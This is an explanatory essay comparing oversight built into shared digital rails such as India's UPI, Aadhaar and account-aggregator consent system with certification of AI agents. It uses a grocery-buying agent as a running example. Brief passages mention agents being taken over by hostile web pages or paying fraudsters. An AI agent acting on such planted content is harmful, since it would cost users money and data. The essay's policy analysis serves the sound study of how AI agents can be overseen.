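# Building oversight into shared digital infrastructure or certifying AI systems: which constrains AI agents better

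## What shared rails, built-in controls and certification are

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions for a user, such as buying goods or filing a form, without the user approving each step. To pay a shop or fetch a bank statement, an agent has to send a request over a network that many others also use, such as a national payment system. Governments can constrain agents in two broad ways. One is through built-in controls, which are rules that the network's software enforces on each request, whatever system sent it. The other is through certification, in which an assessor examines an AI system, or the organisation behind it, and states that it met a given standard at the time.

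*When AI takes over the daily UPI payments*, a newspaper opinion piece (Seth, 2026), describes a user in India who tells an agent to keep the kitchen stocked with groceries for under Rs 2,000 a week, and lists ways this could go wrong. The agent might buy a cheaper product than the one the household likes, or misinterpret "usual groceries". An online platform might steer it towards a more expensive brand. It might also make a logical choice that the user would never have made, or pay a fraudster. Most of these problems could occur with the weekly total still under Rs 2,000. A payment network can check that total, but judging whether the kitchen is properly stocked takes some knowledge of the household.

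The Rs 2,000 limit can bind anyone besides the agent only if the user's wish becomes a mandate, which is an advance authorisation that states what the agent may do, up to what amount and until when. Mandates are already used for payments without AI agents. *Payment System Report, December 2025* (2026), from the Reserve Bank of India, the country's central bank, describes a system that automatically debits customers' accounts under an approved mandate, for things like electricity bills and loan instalments. Such a mandate names the payee in advance, whereas the grocery agent would choose the shop and the items itself.

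### Digital public infrastructure and shared rails

Digital public infrastructure (DPI) is the usual name for shared digital systems for identity, payments and data exchange that are run or governed for public purposes. The G20 digital economy ministers' *Outcome Document and Chair's Statement* (2023) describes DPI as "a set of shared digital systems that should be secure and interoperable" (able to work with one another). This description mixes what DPI is with what it should be, and the ministers called the concept an evolving one. They explained that "public" can refer to public benefit and access, under the oversight of public authorities, so DPI need not belong to the state.

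A shared rail is a narrower idea than DPI. It is a network that many parties must use to complete a kind of transaction. Much DPI consists of shared rails, but a private card network is also a rail. The requirement to use the rail matters because a control on it binds an AI agent only as long as the agent has no other way to complete the task.

India's instant payment system, the Unified Payments Interface (UPI), comes close to that position for small payments. A customer scans a shop's QR code with a phone app and approves the payment, and the money moves between their bank accounts immediately, at any hour. In November 2026 UPI carried 24.72 billion payments worth Rs 31.13 trillion, according to IANS's *Festive cheer* (2026). October, which is a day longer, had 25.47 billion payments, but November set the daily record with an average of 824 million, according to the Free Press Journal's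 *UPI Hits Record 824 Million Daily Transactions In November*. The average payment was Rs 1,259, so a grocery order of Rs 1,900 would not stand out.

The National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI) operates UPI, which makes it a rail operator, the body that writes and enforces a shared rail's technical rules. Outlook Money describes NPCI as an initiative of the central bank and the Indian Banks' Association, and a 2007 law lets the central bank authorise and supervise payment operators. Mathrubhumi, an Indian newspaper, counted 741 banks on UPI in July 2026, and all of them connect on NPCI's terms. Those terms include prices. IANS reported that in autumn 2026 an NPCI committee postponed a new charge on some merchant payments until after the Diwali festival.

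UPI doesn't carry all of India's payments, though. It accounted for 86.7% of them by number in the first half of 2026 but only 9.6% by value, because large sums travel over a different system, according to IANS's *UPI accounts for 86.7 pc of India's payment transaction volumes* (2026). Indians also made about 3.3 billion credit card payments in those six months, against 133 billion on UPI. If UPI's software blocked the grocery agent, the agent could still try a card, and UPI's controls would not apply to that purchase.

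Aadhaar, India's biometric identity system, checks whether people are who they claim to be. An authorised organisation sends the person's Aadhaar number with a fingerprint, an iris or face scan, a one-time code or personal details, and the system compares these with its database. The Ministry of Electronics & IT's *Aadhaar is the world's largest biometric identity system* (2026) reports about 1.34 billion living holders and more than 170 billion checks to date.

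India has a separate rail for financial data. An account aggregator is a licensed company that passes a person's financial records from one institution to another, such as from a bank to a lender, with that person's consent. It is the financial version of a consent manager, an intermediary through which a person gives, reviews and withdraws consent to share data. Each transfer requires a consent artefact, which is a signed, machine-readable record of which data may go to whom, for what purpose and for how long. The data is encrypted in transit and the aggregator cannot read it, which is why SCC Online, a legal publication, calls aggregators "blind conduits". Seventeen companies are registered, according to the Department of Financial Services' *Account Aggregator Framework*. *Account Aggregator Crosses 500 Million Consents* (2026), from Sahamati, the industry's self-regulatory body, reports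 more than 310 million linked accounts.

The Reserve Bank of India (2025) forbids aggregators to keep customers' financial data or support transactions. An agent that used this rail to check a user's bank balance would therefore need another rail to pay for the groceries. NITI Aayog's *Data Empowerment And Protection Architecture* (2020), a draft from the government's policy think tank, proposed extending this model to health and telecoms. The draft strongly supports consent but acknowledges that it "cannot be the only backstop".

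Estonia has run a general-purpose data exchange, X-Road, since 2001. The Estonian Information System Authority's *Introduction of X-tee* (X-tee is the Estonian name) gives the example of drivers, who can leave their licence cards at home because the exchange allows an electronic check. In July 2026 X-Road handled 374.9 million queries among 1,000 organisations, 251 of them government bodies, according to Envisioning's *X-Road national data exchange layer*. According to the technical documentation of X-Road (2019), members register and obtain digital credentials, then exchange data directly with one another, and by default the software signs, time-stamps and logs their messages. X-Road has no central store of everyone's records.

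Operators can build several controls into rails like these. A consent check blocks a data request without a valid consent artefact. A spending cap limits the money that can move under one mandate in a given time, and a rate limit caps how many requests a party may send. An audit log records who did what and when, so others can check it later. In India, writing legal duties into the technical design of systems is called techno-legal regulation.

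In *Why AI needs digital public infrastructure to deliver for citizens*, the consultants Larson, Pande and Chatterjee argue that people trust DPI because privacy and accountability are built into it. They want the same for AI services, both in how the services use data and in how developers train and deploy models. "Built in" can therefore mean built into the rail or built into the AI. The operator of a rail such as a payment network or data exchange controls the rail but not how developers train models.

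### Certification and its neighbours

Evaluation, audit and certification are different, though writers on AI often use the terms interchangeably. An evaluation measures what a system does. A laboratory might run the grocery agent through a thousand simulated weeks and count the weeks in which it overspent, but somebody still has to decide whether that number is good enough. An audit examines records, processes or systems against set criteria and produces findings. An internal or external auditor might read a year of complaints and check whether the maker's staff handled them as company policy requires. In certification, the assessor also states that the agent, or its maker, met the standard, and others can rely on that statement.

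Conformity assessment, a term borrowed from product regulation, is any procedure that shows that a product or organisation meets its requirements. It includes certification by an outsider, testing, inspection and, for many products, a declaration by the manufacturer alone. So an agent that has "passed a conformity assessment" may not have been examined by anyone outside the company.

A licence is permission from a public authority to do something that would be unlawful without it. In India, a company must register with the central bank, the Reserve Bank of India, before it can act as an account aggregator, although bodies under another financial regulator that handle only their own sector's data are exempt. An applicant needs at least Rs 20 million of its own funds, promoters who are "fit and proper", and a plan for a robust IT system. The bank first gives approval in principle, which lasts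 twelve months, and the company must put its technology in place during that time to get its final registration. The bank can later cancel the registration. A company can operate without a certificate from a private assessor unless a law or a contract requires one.

The word "certificate" also has more than one meaning. India's central bank calls its licence for aggregators a "certificate of registration". On X-Road, a certificate is a digital credential that ties a cryptographic key to an organisation. It proves who sent a message but is no evidence of good conduct, so an agent with a valid certificate could still place the wrong order.

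### Where a check sits and when it acts

Checks on AI agents differ in where they apply and when they act. A check can apply to the rail, or to the AI system and the company behind it, and it can act before use, at each transaction, or after harm. There are familiar checks of all six kinds. People who favour oversight "by design" tend to contrast it with checks "after the fact", and to count certification as after the fact, which confuses where a check applies with when it acts.

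| | Before use | At each transaction | After harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| **On the rail** | Registration of members; approval of devices that connect | Consent check; spending cap; rate limit | Reading the audit log; cutting off a member |
| **On the AI system or its maker** | Evaluation; certification; a licence for the maker | The agent's own limits, such as a pause before an unusual purchase | Investigation; withdrawal of a certificate; repair of the agent |

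Assessors need a finished or nearly finished system to examine, but they can examine it before it does any harm. An assessor who tests the grocery agent in March, ahead of an April release, does so before it has bought anything. The weak point is that the assessor's statement describes the agent as it was in March, and the company may change the underlying model in May.

Engineers build an audit log into the rail from the start, but it does not stop any payment as it happens. It becomes useful when a person reads it, typically because something has already gone wrong. According to the Ministry of Electronics & IT, organisations that use Aadhaar must keep their authentication logs for two years so that the holder can consult them and so that they are available for complaints and disputes. X-Road keeps a message log so that a member can prove to a third party that a message arrived, but an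 administrator can install the software with the log switched off. A log may deter misuse if companies expect somebody to read it. It is less clear how much it deters an agent, as opposed to the company that runs it.

Some checks don't fit neatly into one column. An outside auditor with a professional certificate must examine every account aggregator's systems at least once every two years. The audit reviews past conduct, but it is required whether or not anyone has been harmed. Two years is a long time between checks on a rail. Sahamati counts more than 6 billion data fetches in the network's first five years. At that average pace, about 2.4 billion would occur between audits two years apart, and the bank or other institution that holds the data must verify the consent behind each one.

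The aggregators also show that a single rail can combine several kinds of checks: a licence before a company starts, verification of consent at each request, and logs that can be reviewed afterwards. A rail can also require certification, as Aadhaar's rules do for devices. A payment operator could likewise refuse any payment from an agent without a current certificate, so that an examination of the AI system done months earlier would take effect at each transaction.

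## The case for built-in controls and the case for certification

The idea that software can regulate behavior as a legal rule does is older than AI agents. In *Lawrence Lessig on the increasing regulation of cyberspace*, Lessig (2000), then a law professor at Harvard, called code the regulator of the internet. He meant that software and hardware determine what people can do online, much as laws do elsewhere. For example, the internet's basic protocols carry data between networks without checking what it contains or who sent it. This made it hard to censor speech and just as hard to stop people from sharing illegal copies of music. Lessig pointed out that engineers could make both easier by adding software that identified users.

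The essay is partly a warning that if governments keep out of it, private interests will guide programmers' choices about what the code allows. RealJukebox, a program for copying music from CDs, secretly reported to its maker what it found on users' hard disks. Lessig thought a different design might fix this, but that a law treating the data as the user's property would also work well.

Roger Brownsword, a British legal scholar, uses the term "technological management" for designs that make it impossible, or nearly so, to break a rule. One of his examples, discussed in *Is Code Destined to Supersede Law?* (Ződi and Bódig, 2025), is a golf cart with GPS that cannot leave its set path. The club could put up a sign instead, but players could ignore it. *In the year 2061* (Brownsword, 2015) predicted that by then such controls would work alongside legal, moral and social norms. In Brownsword's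 *Law, Technology and Society*, a regulator starts with a view about whether people should do something, and can then express it as a rule or, where the technology exists, build it into a design. In the grocery example, a court could award damages after the agent overspent, or a payment network could refuse the payment that would take the agent past Rs 2,000.

Technological management may suit AI agents better than it suits people. Laws work partly because people fear fines and disgrace. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) notes that people can describe such threats to an agent built on a language model, but that it is unclear how reliably the agent will respond. A payment system can block a transaction whether or not the agent responds to threats.

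### India's techno-legal school

In January 2025 a report from India's IT ministry proposed moving from "command-and-control" regulation to a techno-legal approach, according to the Internet Governance Project's *India's Report on AI Governance Guidelines Development* (2025). The *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), published that November, kept this approach and combined it with voluntary measures and digital public infrastructure. The government's Principal Scientific Adviser released a white paper on the techno-legal approach on 23 January 2026, according to IANS's *Centre releases white paper on strengthening AI governance*. The Indian Institute of Science lists Jain, Thakur and Agarwal as the white paper's authors.

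The main criticism in the whitepaper on AI governance from India's Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser (PSA) is that Indian authorities mostly enforce the law after harm has occurred (DT Next, *Flagging governance risks*). It proposes safeguards at five stages: data collection, data protection, model training, safe inference (running the finished model) and trusted agents (AMLEGALS, *Top 14 Insights from "Techno Legal Whitepaper on Strengthening AI Governance"*). The safeguards include consent-based access to data, audit logs, bias tests, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave), monitoring while the system runs, and controls on agents (Independent Directors Databank, 2026). Larger or riskier deployments would face stricter requirements. India's existing digital public infrastructure, including Aadhaar and UPI, would help automate compliance, which is a central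 aim according to DSCI's *Summary of Office of PSA's Whitepaper on Strengthening AI Governance* (2026).

Only some of these safeguards are controls built into shared infrastructure. A consent check on a data exchange binds every company that requests data through it. Bias tests and red-teaming examine the AI system itself, which is closer to what a certifier does, and the white paper gives that kind of work to an AI Safety Institute. Monitoring software binds only the developers who install it, and the Databank's summary mentions voluntary industry commitments backed by incentives. So "techno-legal" includes measures that depend on a company's cooperation as well as measures that don't.

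### Agent infrastructure

Chan and colleagues distinguish changes to the AI system from agent infrastructure, which they define as technical systems and shared protocols outside the agents that shape how agents interact with the world. They compare this to road safety, where driver training changes the driver, while traffic lights and roundabouts change the road.

Chan and colleagues describe three functions of agent infrastructure: attribution, interaction and response. Attribution connects an agent's actions to a person, a company or a set of facts about the agent. Interaction covers the channels and protocols through which agents act, and response means finding and repairing harm. Suppose the grocery agent pays a fraudster. If the bank had verified the user's identity and linked it to the agent, it could trace the payment to a responsible person without making the name public. An "oversight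 layer" might have flagged the unfamiliar payee and prompted the user to approve the payment. A "rollback" system might recover the money, although Chan and colleagues warn that easy reversals could make users and developers less careful.

They list certification under attribution because a certificate is a claim about an agent. The shop or bank that relies on it needs tools to check that it is genuine and still valid, so in their scheme certification is of little use without infrastructure. They also call agent infrastructure "a platform for policies and norms" rather than a complete solution. Linking an agent to its user, for instance, does not settle which of them, or which company, should pay for a mistake. Their paper is mostly a research agenda, with reasons to build these systems but little evidence of how well they would withstand capable agents.

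### The argument for built-in controls

The best-known Indian argument for built-in controls is about scale. *FAQs and Facts on Techno-Legal Regulation*, by four volunteers from the Indian technology think tank iSPIRT, says that India has neither thousands of judges to hear cases of AI harm nor large numbers of auditors to verify compliance. UPI's payment volume makes this argument plausible. At November's average of 824 million payments a day, one dispute per million payments would mean about 300,000 cases a year, whereas software can check every payment as it happens.

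To get from there to the conclusion that a built-in control will stop a particular harm, four things have to be true:

1. The agent has to pass through the rail.
2. Somebody can write the rule so that a machine can check it.
3. The harm shows in the data that passes through the rail.
4. The operator enforces the rule faithfully.

An agent that can pay by card can avoid any controls built into UPI. Chan and colleagues see the same weakness in "agent channels", separate entrances to a digital service that only agents would use. If few agents use the channel, anyone monitoring it will miss most incidents. They suggest attracting agents with simpler interfaces and looser limits, but warned in 2025 that this might work only until agents learned to use the same websites as people. Agents have since become much better at using those websites.

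One reply is that many useful rules need not distinguish agents from people. A spending cap on a mandate blocks any request that exceeds it, whether from an agent or a person. This works well for limits that people would also accept, but less well for rules meant only for agents, such as a requirement that a human confirm each new payee, because the operator has to know which requests come from agents. Websites use puzzles called CAPTCHAs to tell people from software, but Chan and colleagues consider them unreliable for this purpose.

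Even when every agent uses the rail, the harm may occur elsewhere. In November 2024 the Indian technology writer Rahul Matthan wrote in his column, Ex Machina, that the account aggregator system for data sharing had put most principles of data protection into code, except use limitation, the principle that a company may use data only for the purpose to which the person agreed. A lender that received a bank statement with the customer's consent could also use it to sell insurance, and nothing on the rail would reveal this. Matthan described a proposed remedy that splits up the data and lets several parties compute a result without showing one another their share. That would extend the control beyond the transfer to how companies process data, which is a much bigger engineering job than checking a consent artefact.

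An operator could instead design the rail to inspect more of what passes through it. India chose to make aggregators unable to read the data they transfer in order to protect privacy, so it would have to give up some of that privacy to catch more misuse. Payment networks face a milder version of this tradeoff. UPI needs the payee and the amount to move money, but it doesn't need the shopping list, which many households would rather keep private.

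As for faithful enforcement, Ződi and Bódig argue that control by code mostly moves legal duties to other people rather than abolishing them. A player in the GPS cart has no rule to obey, but the club still decides where the path runs and is itself subject to the law. Likewise, an agent cannot choose to ignore a working spending cap, but NPCI could fail to maintain it. An advantage of built-in controls is that a regulator can supervise one operator more easily than millions of users and their agents. The disadvantage is that a failure by the operator affects everyone at once. If a faulty check wrongly refused one UPI payment in ten thousand, it would block about 82,000 payments a day.

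The operator may also have its own interests. Chan and colleagues suggest that businesses funded by advertising might prefer protocols that make it hard for agents to block adverts. The iSPIRT volunteers acknowledge that powerful people who bypass access checks could use tracking data for surveillance, and they rely on strong cryptography to detect and prevent this. iSPIRT's *FAQs and Facts on Techno-Legal Regulation 2.0* (2025), published later that month, adds that any techno-legal system needs clear measures of success and regular audits. That is sensible, but it requires some of the auditors India is said to be short of, although they would have less to audit because there are far fewer rails than companies using them.

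Another objection is that shared infrastructure is slow to change. The iSPIRT volunteers argue that nobody can list all the ways AI might fail, so regulators should start with a basic technical system and improve it as failures come to light. They also write that a regulator must adapt at least as fast as the system it regulates, which is hard when many parties have to change together. Chan and colleagues cite the protocol that internet networks use to exchange information about where to send traffic, which does not verify that information. In 2008 a Pakistani internet provider trying to block YouTube within the country accidentally took it down worldwide. Engineers have a safer version of the protocol, but networks have been slow to adopt it. A payment operator with legal authority over its members can move faster than a loose federation of networks, though UPI still has to coordinate changes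 across more than 700 banks.

### Rules that call for judgement

A rule that people find clear can still be hard to write as code. *Strict-ish liability?*, a post on Oxford University's *Practical Ethics* blog, describes an experiment in which American researchers asked 52 programmers to automate the enforcement of speed limits, using speeds that a sensor had recorded in a car during a commute of about an hour. The programmers had to decide how to treat a long run of readings above the limit, even though speeding looks ideal for automation because the driver's intentions don't matter and the program only has to compare two numbers. If a car speeds for ten minutes and the sensor takes a reading every second, the program could count one offence or 600. The people who wrote the speed limit had no reason to settle this, since a police officer would normally write one ticket.

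The grocery limit of Rs 2,000 a week raises similar questions. The week could start on Monday or cover any seven consecutive days, and a refund might or might not restore part of the limit. A payment operator can settle such points once, publish the answers and apply them to everyone, so that even people who disagree with the choices can predict the result.

Rules that use words such as "necessary", "reasonable" and "fair" are harder to enforce with software. Data protection rules commonly require companies to collect only the data they need. A consent artefact can state that a lender may have two years of bank statements, and software can block a request for three. But software cannot easily determine whether six months would have been enough for a particular loan. A regulator could set a maximum for each type of loan, which would prevent the worst excesses, but lenders could still often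 collect somewhat more than they need.

If the user tells the agent to pay only "reasonable" prices, an engineer might translate this as no more than 10% above the average at three other shops. The agent would then reject better rice that the household would happily pay extra for, and it would accept a bad deal if all three shops had raised their prices. The 10% rule may still be worth having because grocery orders are too small and numerous for anyone to hold a hearing on each one, but it would be an odd way to decide whether a bank had charged a reasonable rate on a mortgage.

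On fairness, the iSPIRT volunteers answer that they would implement "specific, measurable requirements" that regulators and courts have already defined, so they do not need to encode an ideal. In their example, software calculates each demographic group's share of a dataset and compares it with an official baseline before developers train a model on the data. This would catch a dataset with almost no women in it, but not one that has the right share of women and records years of biased loan decisions, which a model would then learn to repeat. The check also requires data on who is a woman, which a rule on collecting as little data as possible might exclude. The white paper acknowledges this conflict between fairness and data minimisation, according to the Databank's summary, and asks organisations to document how they weigh such trade-offs. Software can confirm that the document exists, but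 a person has to read it to judge whether the reasoning is sound.

The iSPIRT volunteers' general answer is that anyone can automate a policy as long as its rules are unambiguous and computable, with the exceptions written down. That is true, but it moves the difficulty to writing the rules. Ződi and Bódig describe the legal theorist Mireille Hildebrandt's view that written law always needs interpretation, whereas code works without it. With a built-in control, people still have to interpret the rules, but they do it earlier, when the engineers choose the 10% and the three shops. Ződi and Bódig also cite the legal scholar William Lucy, who notes that the law normally allows people a limited range of excuses and that technological management allows none. An operator can write in the exceptions it foresees, but for the rest, users need a person they can complain to.

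In their second essay, the volunteers instead say that regulators should require outcomes and let companies choose the technique. For example, a regulator might require developers to preserve privacy in training but let them pick the method. Such a rule should stay useful longer than one that names a technology. But it loses much of the appeal of a built-in control, because "preserve privacy" is no easier for a machine to check than "be reasonable", and somebody has to examine each method to see whether it works.

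### Matthan and iSPIRT on liability

The IT ministry's report of January 2025 suggested giving everyone in the AI industry a permanent, unique identity and using the consent artefact to record their activities, so that investigators could find out who was to blame for harm. Matthan, who has written a book in favour of embedding regulation in technology, responded in Mint's *The Report on AI Regulation* that having "a techno-legal hammer" does not turn every regulatory problem into a nail. Matthan doubts that the method that worked for data sharing can also decide who is liable for harm from AI.

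Matthan's objections were mostly practical. Consent managers have no means of establishing such identities, and they cannot see the content they pass on. Using them to track people would also undermine the privacy the system was built to protect. A month earlier, in Ex Machina, Matthan had raised a more basic problem. AI systems work with probabilities and can behave differently each time, while the law usually has to reach a yes-or-no decision. Matthan therefore thought the whole approach to liability needed rethinking.

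The iSPIRT volunteers replied in September 2025 that critics were confusing several systems. They said that the consent artefact only controls access to data, and that a separate system called AI Chain would log each use of a model to track liability. They added that a person can have a different identifier for each service, which makes it hard for services to combine their records about that person, and that Aadhaar already offers something similar. Lessig had described a related idea in 2000, a way for visitors to prove digitally that they are adults without revealing anything else about themselves.

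This is a decent answer to the fear that any system of identities must lead to surveillance. The volunteers have more or less accepted Matthan's point about the consent artefact itself, since they give the task to a different system that did not yet exist.

They also conceded in the first essay that current technology may be unable to enforce use limitation or data minimisation in advance, though they believe it can detect violations afterwards. In the second, they wrote that techno-legal methods "may not be suited to directly assign liability" or to impose penalties on their own, but they expect detailed records to help courts and regulators work out what happened. Both positions are reasonable, but they are hard to reconcile with the first essay's claim that techno-legal regulation is the only practicable way to regulate AI at scale. If software can only detect a violation afterwards, India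 still needs people to investigate and punish it, and they preferred software because India has too few judges and auditors.

In the case of the agent that paid a fraudster, a good record would show which model chose the payee, which bank sent the money and what the mandate allowed. The court would still have to decide whether the developer should have anticipated this kind of scam and whether the user was careless. Indian law doesn't yet give engineers much to encode on these questions. *Reforming India's AI Liability Regime* (Menon, Deshmukh and Bharuka, 2026) lists inadequate recognition of the various participants in the AI value chain among the limitations of the country's liability framework.

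### The argument for certification

Much of what matters about an agent never passes through shared infrastructure, so controls built in there can't check it. Before release, an assessor can examine how the grocery agent chooses between two brands, what it does with the household's data and how easily a hostile web page can take control of it. Chan and colleagues suggest that a certificate could state which tools an agent can use, how much autonomy it has and how it handles sensitive information.

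The case for relying on such certificates also has four premises: buyers and regulators cannot inspect the systems themselves, assessors can, the system people use is the one the assessor examined, and a failed assessment has consequences.

The easiest of these to accept is that buyers need help. Chan and colleagues note that evaluating AI is not straightforward, that experiments can mislead in subtle ways, and that outsiders may be unable to tell whether a company's claims about its own agent are true. But they also point out that a customer who hires an agent to write software can test the code without knowing anything about the agent. A household can check its groceries in the same way, but this won't reveal whether the agent passed the household's shopping history to an advertiser, and the household would discover that the agent was vulnerable to fraud only after losing money.

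Regulators have more expertise and legal powers than households, but their staff is limited. iSPIRT's point about scarce auditors is a weaker objection to certification than it may seem, because the work of certification grows with the number of AI systems, not the number of transactions. If ten million households use the same grocery agent, one good examination could benefit all of them.

It is much less certain that assessors can establish what buyers want to know. Some claims are fairly easy to check, such as whether an agent has access to a payment tool. Claims about its future behaviour are harder, and Chan and colleagues doubt that anyone can yet give useful bounds on whether an agent will ever break a safety rule. They therefore want certificates to contain only claims that assessors can support with current science.

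Ruling out rare failures by testing takes a very large number of trials. Suppose an assessor runs the grocery agent through 1,000 simulated weeks and it never overspends. If the true chance of overspending in a week is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent weeks is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% gives *p* of roughly 3/*n*, so the assessor can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. Across ten million households, that would allow up to 30,000 failures a week. To lower that limit to 30 a week, the assessor would need about a million simulated weeks without a failure. Even that assumes that the simulations resemble real life and that nobody is trying to trick the agent. For this harm, a spending cap on the rail is cheaper and more certain than any amount of testing. Testing is most useful for behaviour that no cap can measure.

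Assessors can also be incompetent or too close to the companies that pay them. Chan and colleagues cite the privacy certifier TRUSTe, which often failed to do the checks it advertised.

The premise that people use the same system the assessor examined is probably the weakest of the four. Developers update their models, but even an unchanged model can behave differently from one user to the next. Chan and colleagues distinguish the underlying model from an "agent instance", which has its own user, memory, tools and history. One household might let its grocery agent read email and use a bank account, while another lets its agent only fill a shopping basket. A certificate for the shared model covers neither arrangement very well. Claims about how an instance will behave can also become outdated as it keeps running.

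Assessors could respond by examining the company as well as the agent. An auditor might check that the developer tests every update before release, so that the certificate is useful evidence about the May version as well as the March one. This assurance lasts longer but is less direct, because a company can follow a good procedure and still release a bad agent. Chan and colleagues give the example of auditing a cloud provider to confirm that it runs only agents that have met certain safety standards. They add that audits of companies may achieve little if many users modify agents and run them themselves.

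An agent could carry a digital identifier with its certificate attached, and a bank could check both before accepting a payment. Cryptography can make such an identifier hard to forge. It could also confirm that the model's files have not changed since the examination, but it could not show whether the agent has since read a malicious web page.

Finally, a certificate constrains an agent only if someone treats agents without one differently. Chan and colleagues compare this to web browsers, which warn users about sites that lack a secure connection. If shops and banks preferred agents with certain safeguards, developers would have a reason to add them. Chan and colleagues expect high demand in government and in regulated fields such as health care. A household seems less likely to reject a cheap, convenient grocery agent for lacking a certificate.

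The law could instead attach a consequence to lacking a certificate. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, raises the possibility of adjusting liability for agents through safe harbours, which protect a company from some liability if it meets certain conditions. A current certificate could be one of those conditions. If the law did this, or if a payment operator refused to serve uncertified agents, certification would matter much more than it does when buyers can ignore it. Developers would also have a stronger reason to look for a lenient assessor, so the court or the payment operator would have to decide whose certificates to accept.

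## Consent managers and the limits set on data requests

India's account aggregators have turned a voluntary standard into a condition of access. For about a year, their industry body asked firms to keep their data requests within published limits. Then the aggregators agreed to reject any request that exceeded those limits. The limits apply to firms, not AI agents, but the change offers a rare comparison between a written norm and a built-in control on the same infrastructure.

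### One request, step by step

Suppose a shopkeeper applies for a loan in a lender's app, and the lender wants to see the shopkeeper's bank statements. The first steps below follow Sahamati's (2025) outline for firms joining the network, and the bank's checks come from the Reserve Bank of India's current rules.

1. The lender sends an aggregator a consent request, which states the data it wants, the purpose and the period.
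2. The lender's app redirects the shopkeeper to the aggregator to log in or register.
3. The aggregator asks banks whether they hold accounts for this person, and the shopkeeper links the right ones with a one-time password.
4. The shopkeeper accepts or rejects the request. On acceptance, the aggregator creates a consent artefact and signs it digitally.
5. The aggregator presents the artefact to the bank. The bank checks that the consent is valid, that the dates and usage match, and that the aggregator is genuine.
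6. The bank signs the statements and sends them, encrypted, to the aggregator, which checks the lender's identity and passes them on.
7. The lender decrypts the statements and decides on the loan.

The bank must respond in real time, so no official reads the request. The bank must also log every request and how it responded.

The Reserve Bank requires an artefact to contain the customer's identity, the type of information, the purpose, the recipients, the dates on which the consent begins and expires, and the aggregator's identity and signature. It must also include an address that receives a notification each time someone uses the artefact to get data. The bank can add other fields. A technical standard from its IT subsidiary adds details such as a numbered code for the purpose, whether the lender gets every transaction or only a summary, how often it may fetch data, and how far back each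 fetch may go. Another field, called data life, states how long the lender may use the data after receiving it.

This is a clear improvement on emailing a PDF or giving a lender one's bank password. Aggregators are not allowed to ask for passwords or PINs, and the bank's signature makes a statement hard to forge. Lenders reported no fraud in statements they received this way, according to *Trust and Awareness Will Be Key for Open Finance Adoption in India* by CGAP, a research partnership on financial inclusion. The customer can also withdraw consent, in whole or in part, and the aggregator then sends the bank a new consent artefact. Withdrawal only stops later fetches, so the lender still has the data it has already received.

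Even a precise consent artefact can be hard to read. A consent that lasts a year and allows 13 months of history per fetch covers 25 months of statements, because the last fetch can include everything up to the final day. In an example from Sahamati's *Common FAQs on Fair Use Template Library*, a customer who approves such a request on 17 November 2024 sees a statement period that runs from October 2023 to November 2025, almost half of which is still in the future.

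### Who set the terms

These steps don't limit what the lender can ask for. The bank checks a request against the artefact, which records what the lender requested and the customer accepted, so an artefact for ten years of data is as valid as one for ten days.

For *Tech Tools to Facilitate and Manage Consent*, Tripti Jain of the Internet Democracy Project, an Indian research group, interviewed eleven people who had designed, built or criticised the account aggregator system. The interviews took place between November 2020 and January 2021, when the first aggregator had launched only a beta app. In *Strengthening the account aggregator ecosystem*, a policy brief based on that study, Jain concluded that requesting firms could dictate the terms of consent and obtain any information they saw fit. Customers could accept or refuse the terms but not negotiate them. Jain recommended that the Reserve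 Bank consult the public and then set a standard for each kind of use, specifying who may collect which data and how long they may keep it.

The concern proved justified. Sahamati's *Defining Fair Use in the Account Aggregator Ecosystem* (2024) reports that personal finance apps, which show people their spending and investments in one place, were fetching data through the system nearly eight times a day. Users' consents lasted one to five years and let the apps keep using the data for up to ten. The apps also used the purpose codes for wealth management and personal finance interchangeably, which made the stated purpose much less informative.

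Sahamati's remedy was a set of "fair use templates". Each template covers one purpose and sets maximum values for the fields of the artefact. For personal finance apps, the limits are 45 fetches a month, a consent of one year and a data life of one month. An app can therefore fetch a customer's data 540 times before it has to ask again, whereas a five-year consent at the old rate would have allowed 14,400 fetches from one tap.

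These are the limits for some common purposes, taken from Sahamati's 2024 presentation and its FAQs.

| Purpose | Fetches | Bank history per fetch | Consent lasts | Data life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding on a loan | One | 14 months | 1 month | 1 month |
| Monitoring a borrower | 5 a month | 6 months | Term of the loan, up to 5 years | 1 month |
| Collecting an overdue loan | 1 a day | 1 day | Term of the loan, up to 8 years | 1 month |
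| Personal finance app | 45 a month | 13 months | 1 year | 1 month |
| Verifying a bank account | One | 1 day | 1 day | 1 day |

The firms that request data proposed most of these numbers, in councils that Sahamati organised, and a Sahamati committee approved them. *Fair Use Explained*, a Sahamati presentation by Srikanta, explains the monthly limit of 45 fetches. It allows 31 for a daily refresh and five more because some institutions release investment records only two years at a time, so ten years of history takes five fetches. The other nine allow for extra fetches when data is poor or inconsistent. The council chose a monthly limit over a daily one because people use such apps more on some days than on others. It limited consents to one year so that an app could not keep collecting data indefinitely about customers who had stopped using it.

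So the number has a rationale, though a generous one. A regulator or a consumer group might have asked whether a budgeting app needs to refresh every day for someone who opens it twice a month. Firms may ask for less than the maximum, and Sahamati urges them to, but the templates don't require it. But the firms knew which limits would break their products. That probably made the templates easier to enforce later, since few firms could call them unworkable.

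### From advice to rejection

Sahamati published the first five templates in May 2024 and three more that August. They were advisory. In February 2025, Sahamati (2025) asked the aggregators to make sure their clients complied, preferably by the end of that month. It also passed on a suggestion from its committees that aggregators build software to spot requests outside the limits.

Not all firms met that deadline. On 30 April, Sahamati reported in *Implementation of Fair Use Templates* (2025) that many had adopted the templates but "a considerable number" had not. It announced that all the aggregators had agreed to check every request automatically and reject those that exceeded the limits. The circular gives the starting date for these checks as 31 May in some places and 1 June in others. Firms had until 15 May to adjust.

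The evidence that written norms failed is decent but incomplete, and it doesn't establish that only enforcement could have worked. Sahamati didn't say how many firms had failed to comply, or how far over the limits they were. Five of the thirteen templates came out after August 2024, so some firms had had much less than a year to change their systems. Others may have put off engineering work that nobody required. Still, conditions favoured quick voluntary compliance, because Sahamati had asked twice in writing and these were regulated financial firms whose own representatives had helped to write the limits.

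The new check works in two stages. Sahamati's *FIU Adoption of Fair Use Framework for AA* (2025), a presentation for requesting firms, tells them to declare which template they are using. The aggregator compares the consent request, and later each data fetch, with that template. If either exceeds the limits, the firm receives a standard web error code, 412, and no data. The aggregators log all deviations and report the overall percentage to Sahamati.

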